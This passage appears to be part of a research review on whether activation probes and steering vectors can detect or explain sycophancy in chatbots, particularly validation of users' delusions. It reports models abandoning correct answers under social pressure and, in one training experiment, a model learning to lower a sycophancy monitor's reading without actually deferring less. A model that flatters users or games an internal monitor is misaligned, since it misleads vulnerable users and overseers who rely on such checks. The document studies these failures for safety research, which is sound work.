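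The judge could also be wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the same judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions. They checked it on pairs of texts, one it had scored below 20 for sycophancy and one above 70, and two human raters agreed with it on 90% and 93% of the pairs. That is good agreement for clear cases, but the training experiment moved the judge's average score by only 4 to 7 points, and people may not notice differences that small.

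Adding the projection to the reward made the disagreement worse. The projection fell by more than one standard deviation, while the judge's score didn't change significantly. This happened partly because lowering the projection by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, so training concentrated on the projection. When the untrained model read the new answers, the projection fell by 2.01, about 73% of the full drop of 2.76. The remaining 27% came from changes in how the trained model processed the text. The model had mostly learned to write in a way that scored low on the vector without deferring any less.

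In an ordinary conversation, nothing trains the model against the reading, so a gap this large is less likely. But the result shows that a low sycophancy reading doesn't guarantee independence, and that a developer who trains against a vector can't keep using that vector as a check. The experiment covered only one model, one task, and one weighting of the penalties.

### A direction that steers but doesn't mark sycophantic text

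In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire found a related gap in another model of about the same size. Their main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model. It becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model factual questions, objected to its answers with lines such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often it changed them.

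In one study, researchers built a sycophancy direction that could steer the model, then used it to look for sycophantic replies in the training data, but it helped little. The tokens with the highest readings formed much the same patterns as the top tokens for random directions, and they didn't match the replies that a judge considered sycophantic. When another language model described what those tokens had in common, it mostly listed formatting, boilerplate and the boundaries of sequences. Removing 30,000 pairs based on the readings made the trained model only slightly less sycophantic.

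The judge had labelled fewer than 1% of the replies sycophantic, so there may have been few sycophantic replies to detect with the direction. Fel and colleagues think the model learns sycophancy from the data as a whole. The preferred replies came from a large model that gives in to users far more often than the small model that wrote the rejected ones, and training may pass on that difference even when no single reply looks sycophantic.

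Fel and colleagues used the same direction in a different way, which worked well. During training, the model computes how strongly it favours the preferred reply over the rejected one, and they penalised it to the extent that this preference depended on the sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level, and the model still gained the abilities that this stage normally provides. Lowering the reward for replies with a high reading did no better than training more gently. Adding the projection to the reward had similarly failed in the Qwen experiment.

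A direction can therefore strongly affect whether a model gives in to the user and still be a poor way to label text as sycophantic, which is how it is used when someone plots a sycophancy curve over a delusional conversation.

The training also made the original direction somewhat less accurate. Its AUROC for telling sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases fell from 0.981 to 0.931, although a newly fitted probe still separated them perfectly. A developer who keeps updating a chatbot would have to keep refitting its vectors.

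### A direction that disappeared under checking

Both of these studies started from a direction that could at least steer the model. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Saad Aamir and Muhammad Awais Bin Adil looked for a direction that shows when a model is about to give in, testing Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions. After the model's first answer, the user expressed doubt, claimed to be an expert, said the answer was upsetting, or said everyone else disagreed. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama 43.1%.

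The researchers used a language model to judge whether Qwen and Llama had given way, because searching replies for the correct answer underestimated how often they did by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, "Mars", so a search would count it as correct even though the model gave way.

They took the reading at the last token before the second answer, so the wording of that answer couldn't influence it. A model often gave way to one objection and resisted another on the same question. For each such question, they subtracted the average activation before resisting from the average before giving way, then averaged these differences across questions.

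In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, a direction seemed to separate the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81, but the researchers had scored it on the same cases they used to build it. When an activation *x* is one of *n* in an average, it contributes *x*/*n* to that average, which adds (*x* · *x*)/*n* to its own projection. This amount is always positive, so each case's score shifts towards the correct side. With 1,536 numbers in each activation and only 52 cases, the effect is strong enough to produce a convincing direction from meaningless labels. One clue was that the AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer.

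Aamir and Bin Adil guarded against this with four checks:

1. **Leave out whole questions.** They built the direction without any of the cases for one question, scored those cases, and repeated this for every question. Leaving out single cases isn't enough, because the others for the same question are nearly identical.
2. **Shuffle the labels.** They randomly swapped "gave way" and "resisted" within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure, to see what score meaningless labels produce.
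3. **Look for something known to be there.** They used the same method to find a direction for whether the user had objected at all.
4. **Set the pass mark in advance.** A usable direction had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 and score at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

The pilot's score fell to 0.53, close to chance, on questions left out of the calculation. The table gives results for the full sample of 355 cases for Qwen and 313 for Llama.

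| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases that built the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Questions left out | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Control direction, questions left out | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.58 means that if we pick at random one case where the model gave way and one where it resisted, the first has the higher reading 58% of the time. That is too weak for a monitor. Qwen's result is slightly above its threshold, but it is the best of 28 layers, so it may well be luck.

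Studies of delusional conversations need the same checks, adapted to their material. Neighbouring turns share almost all of their text, so these studies should hold out whole conversations, and preferably every conversation about the same delusion. Otherwise a direction could score well by tracking topics such as simulations or awakened machines. The control should also be harder than the one used here, in which prompts with and without an objection differ in length and format. The perfect score on that control shows that the method works, but not that it could detect a faint signal.

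A larger model might have a direction even though none was found in these two very small ones. The signal might also be spread over several directions, follow a curved boundary, or be stronger in another part of the network. Qwen gave way most often to simple doubt (49.7%), and Llama when the user was upset (52.4%). If each kind of pressure works through a different mechanism, averaging over all four could cancel much of the signal.

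The result is consistent with the evidence that readings taken before a reply can be informative. Karny and colleagues found that the projection at the end of a system prompt rose with the level of sycophancy the prompt explicitly requested. Aamir and Bin Adil's models had no such instruction, and neither does a chatbot talking to a deluded user. It is probably much easier to detect that a model has been told to flatter than to detect that it is about to flatter without being told to.

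### The signal in the attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, got much higher scores from slightly larger models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They asked each model a question, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and compared cases where the model abandoned a correct answer with cases where it kept one. A probe on Gemma's residual stream at layer 15 distinguished the two kinds of case with 99.6% accuracy.

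The difference in model size can hardly explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is the text available to the probes. Genadi and colleagues' examples include the model's second answer. In the pair they print, the sycophantic answer begins "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and the other begins "I understand your doubt, but actually". Those words make the two answers easy for a probe to tell apart, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil took their reading before the model had written any such words.

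Genadi and colleagues also probed each attention head separately and found that only a small group in the middle layers predicted sycophancy well. They then used the probes' directions to steer each part of the model away from sycophancy. The table shows how often the models still abandoned a correct answer.

| Where the researchers steered | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
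| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Selected attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

A nearly perfect probe in the residual stream gave a direction that had no useful effect on Gemma. On Llama, its effect was no larger than that of a random direction in the attention heads. So a reading can match what the model says almost perfectly and still have little to do with why the model says it. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis also come from the residual stream, but researchers compute them from averages instead of training a probe. Directions computed this way have often steered models successfully.

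The attention heads that best predicted sycophancy attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's apology. The apology may matter in long conversations because once a model has written "You are correct to question me", that phrase becomes part of the text it is continuing and may make a retraction more likely. This would fit the context-role account, although attention patterns alone can't establish it.

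However, a model can apologise without retracting its answer. After steering, Gemma still told one user "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", then repeated its correct answer that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. If the reading mainly tracked apologies, it would wrongly mark this reply as sycophantic. It could also miss a reply that calmly accepts a false premise without apology or flattery, which is the more dangerous mistake with a deluded user.

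### Predicting a reply from its first words

A reading would be more useful if it could predict a sycophantic reply before the model has written most of it. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu tested this on five-turn conversations. In some, the user asked a question with a false assumption, such as why swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, and pushed back up to four times. In others, the model had to defend an assigned position in a debate while the user kept disagreeing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu produced about 14,000 scenarios in all.

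A model may also repeat a false assumption because it lacks the correct information. To rule this out, the researchers had the models choose between each false assumption and its correction, outside the conversation. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose correctly 98.7% of the time, and 97.1% of the time for questions on which it had accepted the assumption at once, so a lack of information rarely explains why it accepted them.

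The researchers then predicted whether each reply would be sycophantic, using activations from the point where the model had written 5% to 10% of it. Their method compresses the activations up to that point into a summary of 128 numbers, and learns to make each summary predictable from the one before. When they also trained the summaries on examples labelled as sycophantic or not, a simple difference between averages predicted the outcome better than any classifier they applied to the raw activations. Without those labels, the summaries predicted it less well, but still better than chance. The same method also did best in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

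This is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal sycophancy early in a reply during a multi-turn conversation. It doesn't show that they reveal more than the words do, because every method in the comparison used activations. In the swimming example, the model corrects the user four times and then gives way in a reply that begins "You're right", and a reader could make a fair guess about the rest from those two words. For another behaviour in the same paper, the researchers reported how well a predictor does from only the topic of the scenario. A similar comparison for sycophancy would use the conversation and the first few words of the reply.

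Baez and colleagues' word classifier nearly matched their probes on Gemma's finished replies, but not on Llama's. Activations may therefore add information beyond the words in some models and very little in others.

The prediction also covers only the current reply. A monitor could use it to interrupt a chatbot that is about to endorse a delusion. To help decide between the three accounts, a reading would have to predict what happens in later turns, for example whether a model that is still hedging at turn 3 will endorse the delusion by turn 10.

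### Giving way or taking in evidence

A reading that predicts when a model will change its answer may not be measuring sycophancy, since a model should change its answer when it receives good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared two situations in four open models. In one, the model had answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and received a reference note with the relevant facts. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave way to the user's suggestion in 70.5% of the first cases and corrected itself in 60.7% of the second.

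The neurons and attention heads behind giving way to pressure overlapped substantially with those behind accepting a justified correction, and the steering directions for the two behaviours pointed partly the same way. A vector built from cases of giving way would therefore probably also show a raised reading when a model sensibly accepts a correction. Training against one behaviour often damaged the other. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama to resist pressure reduced unsupported changes by 32.9 percentage points but also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points.

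This fits the argument by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad that factual sycophancy is a useful habit taken too far. It also makes readings from delusional conversations harder to interpret, because deluded users usually present coincidences, screenshots, calculations and the chatbot's earlier replies as evidence for their claims. If the model treats this material as it would a reference note, a high reading would mean that its assessment of the claim has changed, and someone would still have to examine the evidence to judge whether the change was justified.

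### Evidence from a production model

All of these experiments used open models, most of them small. Evidence about the models behind commercial chatbots has to come from their developers, and the existing evidence is about the broader question of how internal directions relate to text.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that they found a vector for each concept, and that the vectors were arranged similarly to how people relate emotions to one another. It also reports that these vectors and the model's text could change together or separately, depending on how the researchers manipulated the model. A production model can therefore show the same kind of mismatch as the small Qwen model, so neither the internal readings nor the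 text can substitute for the other.

Hollowell repeated the study's representation analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. He extracted vectors for 171 emotions from 205,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension, from unpleasant to pleasant, correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The base model thus represents emotions in a broadly similar way to Claude. Finding an emotion vector in a chatbot is therefore not evidence that post-training gave it an emotional disposition, and the same caution applies to sycophancy vectors.

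His results also show why peaks should be interpreted cautiously. At least 52% of the emotion vectors reached their highest value on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a text contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Someone who uses the highest point of a token-by-token curve to find the moment when a chatbot became sycophantic could easily pick a token with no relevant meaning, such as a comma. Averaging over a reply partly avoids this problem.

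A high reading may also come from text the model is merely processing. The sycophantic-praise feature that *Scaling Monosemanticity* found in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to dialogue in which characters flatter rulers with lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable", even though Claude itself isn't flattering anyone. In a delusional conversation, a similar feature could respond when the user pastes in praise from another chatbot, or when the model describes flattery to warn against it.

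Developers of commercial chatbots are best placed to test this, because they have the models and the conversations. They could measure activations along the sycophancy direction as a model replies to deluded users, then check whether these readings predict clinicians' judgements of later replies better than the text alone does. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

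## Does changing a direction show what caused the validation?

A reading can't show by itself why a chatbot validated a delusion, however well it matches the text. A low Assistant Axis reading may accompany validation only because both follow from what the user has just written. Steering tests whether pushing the model along a direction changes its response. But if the push stops the validation, that doesn't by itself show that the model's earlier position along that direction caused it.

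A steering experiment can show that an intervention prevents validation without showing what produced the validation. Similarly, aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using refusal as an example. If activations at some layer differ between refused and answered requests, a researcher can detect refusal from that layer. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, the change affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

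### Sceptics, judges and a purpose-built vector

*Playing Devil's Advocate* tested whether sycophancy could be reduced without a sycophancy vector. The researchers took vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) from the library that Lu and colleagues had released. Each vector points from the model's default responses to its responses in the role, and was made without sycophancy data. For comparison, the researchers used about 2,000 multiple-choice questions to build a targeted sycophancy vector in the usual way, as a difference between averages.

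They tested the vectors on 300 philosophical questions, each with one answer that matches the user's stated opinion and one that doesn't. The score is the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other answer, so a positive score means the model leans towards agreeing. Without steering, the average score was 1.01 for Gemma 2 27B and 3.00 for Qwen 3 32B. The table shows how much each push changed the score and, in percentage points, the share of agreeing answers.

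| Push | Gemma: score | Gemma: agreeing answers | Qwen: score | Qwen: agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the targeted sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Towards Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Towards Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Towards Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random direction (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

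On average, the three role directions reduced the score 68% as much as the targeted vector did on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen, even though they are nearly perpendicular to it (absolute cosines below 0.17).

In Qwen, the small overlap could explain the whole effect of steering, because the role vectors point very slightly away from sycophancy and a small component of a push can have a large effect. It can't explain the effect in Gemma, where the overlap is zero or points slightly *towards* sycophancy. At the layer where the researchers steered, pushing Gemma towards Skeptic made the model agree with users less, but someone watching only its reading on the sycophancy vector would have missed this improvement, because the reading stayed the same or rose a little.

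A role's name is a poor guide to what its vector does. Sycophancy also fell when Gemma was steered towards two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, and when Qwen was steered away from them. If successful steering revealed the cause, Gemma would be sycophantic because it is too little like a contrarian, and Qwen because it is too much like one. In Gemma, the Judge vector is more similar to the Peacekeeper vector (a cosine of 0.65) than to the Scientist or Contrarian vector, but steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper hardly changed the score.

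The researchers also tried the Assistant Axis, which lowered the score by 0.38 on Gemma and by 2.41 on Qwen, a larger drop on Qwen than the vector built for the purpose produced. If whatever stops the agreement must also have caused it, these experiments would show that a sycophancy direction, Qwen's distance from three critical roles and its position along the Assistant Axis each caused its agreement.

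### How much of the effect any push would have

For Qwen in particular, part of the reduction in score may come simply from disturbing the model. Ten random vectors lowered its score by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 (last row of the table). The three critical roles lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that average. The targeted vector did no better when compared with random vectors at its own setting. Qwen's unsteered score of 3.00 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the agreeing answer, and almost any interference will probably weaken so strong a preference.

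The targeted vector, Skeptic and Devil's Advocate look somewhat better when measured by the share of agreeing answers. They cut it by 17 to 21 points on Qwen, while random vectors at the roles' setting cut it by only 1.6. Judge cut it by 4.4, so it seems mostly to have lowered Qwen's confidence in its agreeing answers without reversing them. The researchers did not test whether the differences from random vectors were statistically significant.

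A larger set of controls comes from Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, who steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy. He compared each learned direction with three kinds of substitute:

- a random direction of the same length
- a direction computed from the same examples after shuffling their labels
- a random direction scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned one did

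The learned directions shifted the probability of the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the substitutes had almost no effect. For sycophancy, steering also changed free-form answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge's average score was 1.35 when Raj steered the models away from sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he steered them towards it.

So learned directions usually have an effect that arbitrary pushes don't. But Raj averaged the results of pushes meant to increase a behaviour and pushes meant to decrease it. A random vector that always made the model less decided would help in one case and hurt in the other, so the two effects could cancel out. He also limited the strength of his pushes to protect performance on three standard tests. His results therefore don't show that the random effect on Qwen 3 32B was a fluke. He also notes that a direction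 can have a specific effect without being the model's only representation of the behaviour.

### Why several directions can stop the same behaviour

Changing a model's activation along a direction can remove a behaviour even if that direction played no part in producing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the log-odds of a model endorsing a delusion equal the first number in its activation, which represents flattery, minus the second, which represents caution. At turn 1 the activation is (1, 2), so the log-odds are −1 and the model endorses the delusion 27% of the time. By turn 10 the log-odds have risen to 2, and it does so 88% of the time. More flattery or less caution could have caused the rise, and a researcher can try to reverse it by changing either number, whichever one caused it.

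| What changed by turn 10 | Activation | After subtracting 3 from flattery | After adding 3 to caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery rose | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (4, 5) |
| Caution fell | (1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (1, 2) |

All four steered activations have log-odds of −1, so both remedies work completely whichever change caused the problem. A researcher who tried only the second remedy would see the endorsement stop and might report that the model had lost its caution, even if its caution had never changed. The readings over the ten turns would show which change had occurred, if both directions kept the same meaning throughout the conversation.

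As vectors, the two remedies are (−3, 0) and (0, 3). They are at right angles and differ by (3, 3), a push that raises flattery and caution equally and so doesn't change the log-odds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives the general form of this argument. For a small push *v*, the change in the model's output is approximately *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix recording how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. If some nonzero vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. Infinitely many different pushes are then indistinguishable by their results, and we can't tell from the text which of them matches the model's own representation.

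Their experiments support this less firmly than the algebra does. For five traits, including agreeableness, they extracted one vector by subtracting averages and another by finding the direction in which activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet steering with either vector produced text with similar scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. In another test, they added a perpendicular component to a working vector and found little difference in the trait, but they were still steering with the working vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* is better evidence because it used nearly perpendicular vectors on their own.

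The angle between the directions for two behaviours only weakly predicts how pushing a model along one direction affects the other behaviour. Raj tested this for every pair of seven behaviours. The cosine between the directions had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect, and the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the effect.

A behaviour can also persist after a direction that can produce it is removed. *Gotta Catch them all* tested this for its three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma 2. The researchers added the eight main directions for each kind to the model's activations under a neutral prompt. This reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. They then removed the directions while the model was following a sycophantic prompt. This caused less than 7% of the disruption that blanking out the whole layer would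 have, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. They conclude that the model represents these behaviours redundantly.

The removal was fairly mild because it applied only to the last token at one layer. Later layers could still pick up the sycophantic instruction from earlier tokens. A delusional conversation has the same redundancy on a much larger scale. After fifty turns of validation, thousands of earlier tokens contain the chatbot's flattery and the user's theory, and removing one direction from the current token leaves those tokens unchanged.

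### The best lever and a lever that failed

A November 2026 comparison suggests that researchers can't identify causes just by finding the vector that steers best, because that vector may not describe what went wrong. Fel and colleagues built three sycophancy vectors for OLMo 3, steered the model with each at the layer where that vector worked best, and again counted how often the model changed its answer after a challenge.

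The first vector was the difference between the model's average activations before and after preference training, on conversations in which the trained model had given in. The other two used only the model from before that training and compared replies that gave in with replies that held firm. For one of these vectors, the replies were just an answer letter, and for the other they added a short phrase, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response".

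The vector with the short phrases was clearly the most effective. Depending on the direction of the push, the model changed its answer 90% of the time or never, and its replies stayed coherent. A random direction could lower the rate only to 43%. The vector taken from the training stage that had made the model more sycophantic was less effective. It probably also contained everything else that the training had changed, which would make it imprecise even if it included the cause.

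The most effective vector may work partly because of wording. The tokens it responded to most were related to stance or agreement only in the first eight layers, where it picked up the opening words of the replies used to build it. Steering a model to begin with an apology could well make it change its answer, since a changed answer normally follows an apology. If so, the vector could be very good at controlling capitulation without explaining much about why the model capitulates when it isn't steered.

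A steering experiment that fails to change the model's text is no easier to interpret than one that succeeds. In *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations*, the exploratory blog post on Qwen3-14B, the researcher subtracted a sycophancy vector while the model talked with an increasingly cynical simulated user. The internal readings moved as expected, but the text didn't become less sycophantic. Even at the strongest setting described, the model answered a complaint about fake friendships with "You're hitting on something really crucial" and continued in the user's cynical tone.

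The researcher attributes this result to the vector being too narrow. It came from asking the model to act "very sycophantic" in short answers, so it probably captured a mixture of tones associated with playing a flatterer, and matching a cynic's mood may use other directions. The result could also mean that sycophancy did not cause the mirroring. The researcher judged the outcome from examples, without a sycophancy score, but the post does show that deliberately lowering the sycophancy reading can still leave a reply that a reader would call sycophantic.

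### What capping leaves open

The replayed conversations in Lu and colleagues' study don't show that persona drift caused the validation, either. Capping held Qwen near its assistant persona, which was enough to prevent the validation in the sentience conversation. But as in the invented example, capping may have added caution to a model whose flattery had risen for some other reason.

In their insider-trading case, Qwen was still willing to play the information broker under capping, but it refused the unethical requests or redirected the user to legal alternatives. The assistant end of the axis therefore seems to promote harmlessness separately from the role the model is playing, so capping could also restrain a chatbot that had taken on a role or had always been inclined to flatter.

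#### Capping a random direction

A test of whether the Assistant Axis itself matters should start by comparing it with a direction unrelated to the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues do not appear to have made this comparison. They found the first principal component of their persona space equally effective, but it overlaps too much with the Assistant Axis to serve as a control. The comparison is important here because the model in the sentience conversation was Qwen 3 32B, whose agreement fell under random pushes in *Playing Devil's Advocate*.

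The control would need to match the size of the intervention. In the earlier capping example, the cap moved the tenth reply's activation by 1.8, so the control should also move it by 1.8, at the same layers and tokens. A random direction is a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it will mostly miss whatever the model is using. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering, adds two stricter controls. The first is a random direction within the eight dimensions where activations vary most. The second uses the original pairs of examples but flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, which is meant to remove the link with the label while keeping everything else. For the Assistant Axis, the second control would mean pairing default and role-play answers to the same question and swapping them in about half of the pairs.

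#### Capping a sycophancy direction

Testing the approval-disposition account requires its own version of the experiment. Replacing the minimum in the capping formula with a maximum sets a ceiling instead of a floor. Suppose a researcher replays the invented conversation and caps the sycophancy reading at 3.8, its level in the first reply. The tenth reply's activation moves from (6, 4) to (4.2, 1.6). This lowers its sycophancy reading from 6.8 to 3.8 but leaves its Assistant Axis reading at 2.4, well below the default.

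If Qwen stopped validating the theory under this ceiling, restoring the assistant persona would not be the only way to stop the validation, and the success of the original capping would be weak evidence about the cause. If Qwen kept validating the theory, that would give some support to persona drift as the cause, but only if the sycophancy vector can change replies to a deluded user. The result with the cynical user is a reason not to assume that it can. Raj also found that sycophancy vectors have less effect on subjects other than the one they were built from. He built vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other subject. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

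#### Inducing drift without a delusional user

Both of those controls try to stop validation. Researchers could also try to cause it by steering the model away from its assistant persona without a delusional conversation beforehand. Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, but they didn't measure validation. They found that the models took on assigned roles more readily and that jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers significantly, so a direction can evidently be better at preventing a behaviour than at producing it. This is a reason to doubt that steering away from the Assistant would cause validation.

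For delusions, a researcher could give Qwen a first message in which a user mentions one mildly implausible belief without any pressure, and lower Qwen's Assistant Axis reading to the level it reached when Qwen endorsed the theory of AI sentience. The steering should stay within the range that real conversations produce, because strong steering can wreck a model's output. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steering Qwen too far towards Pacifist left it repeating "the truth that is the truth".

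If the model endorsed the belief more often than it did under random pushes of the same size, that would show that leaving the assistant persona can cause validation even without a long conversation. If its replies turned mystical but still questioned the belief, that would suggest another cause, perhaps the fifty turns of shared history that this user doesn't have.
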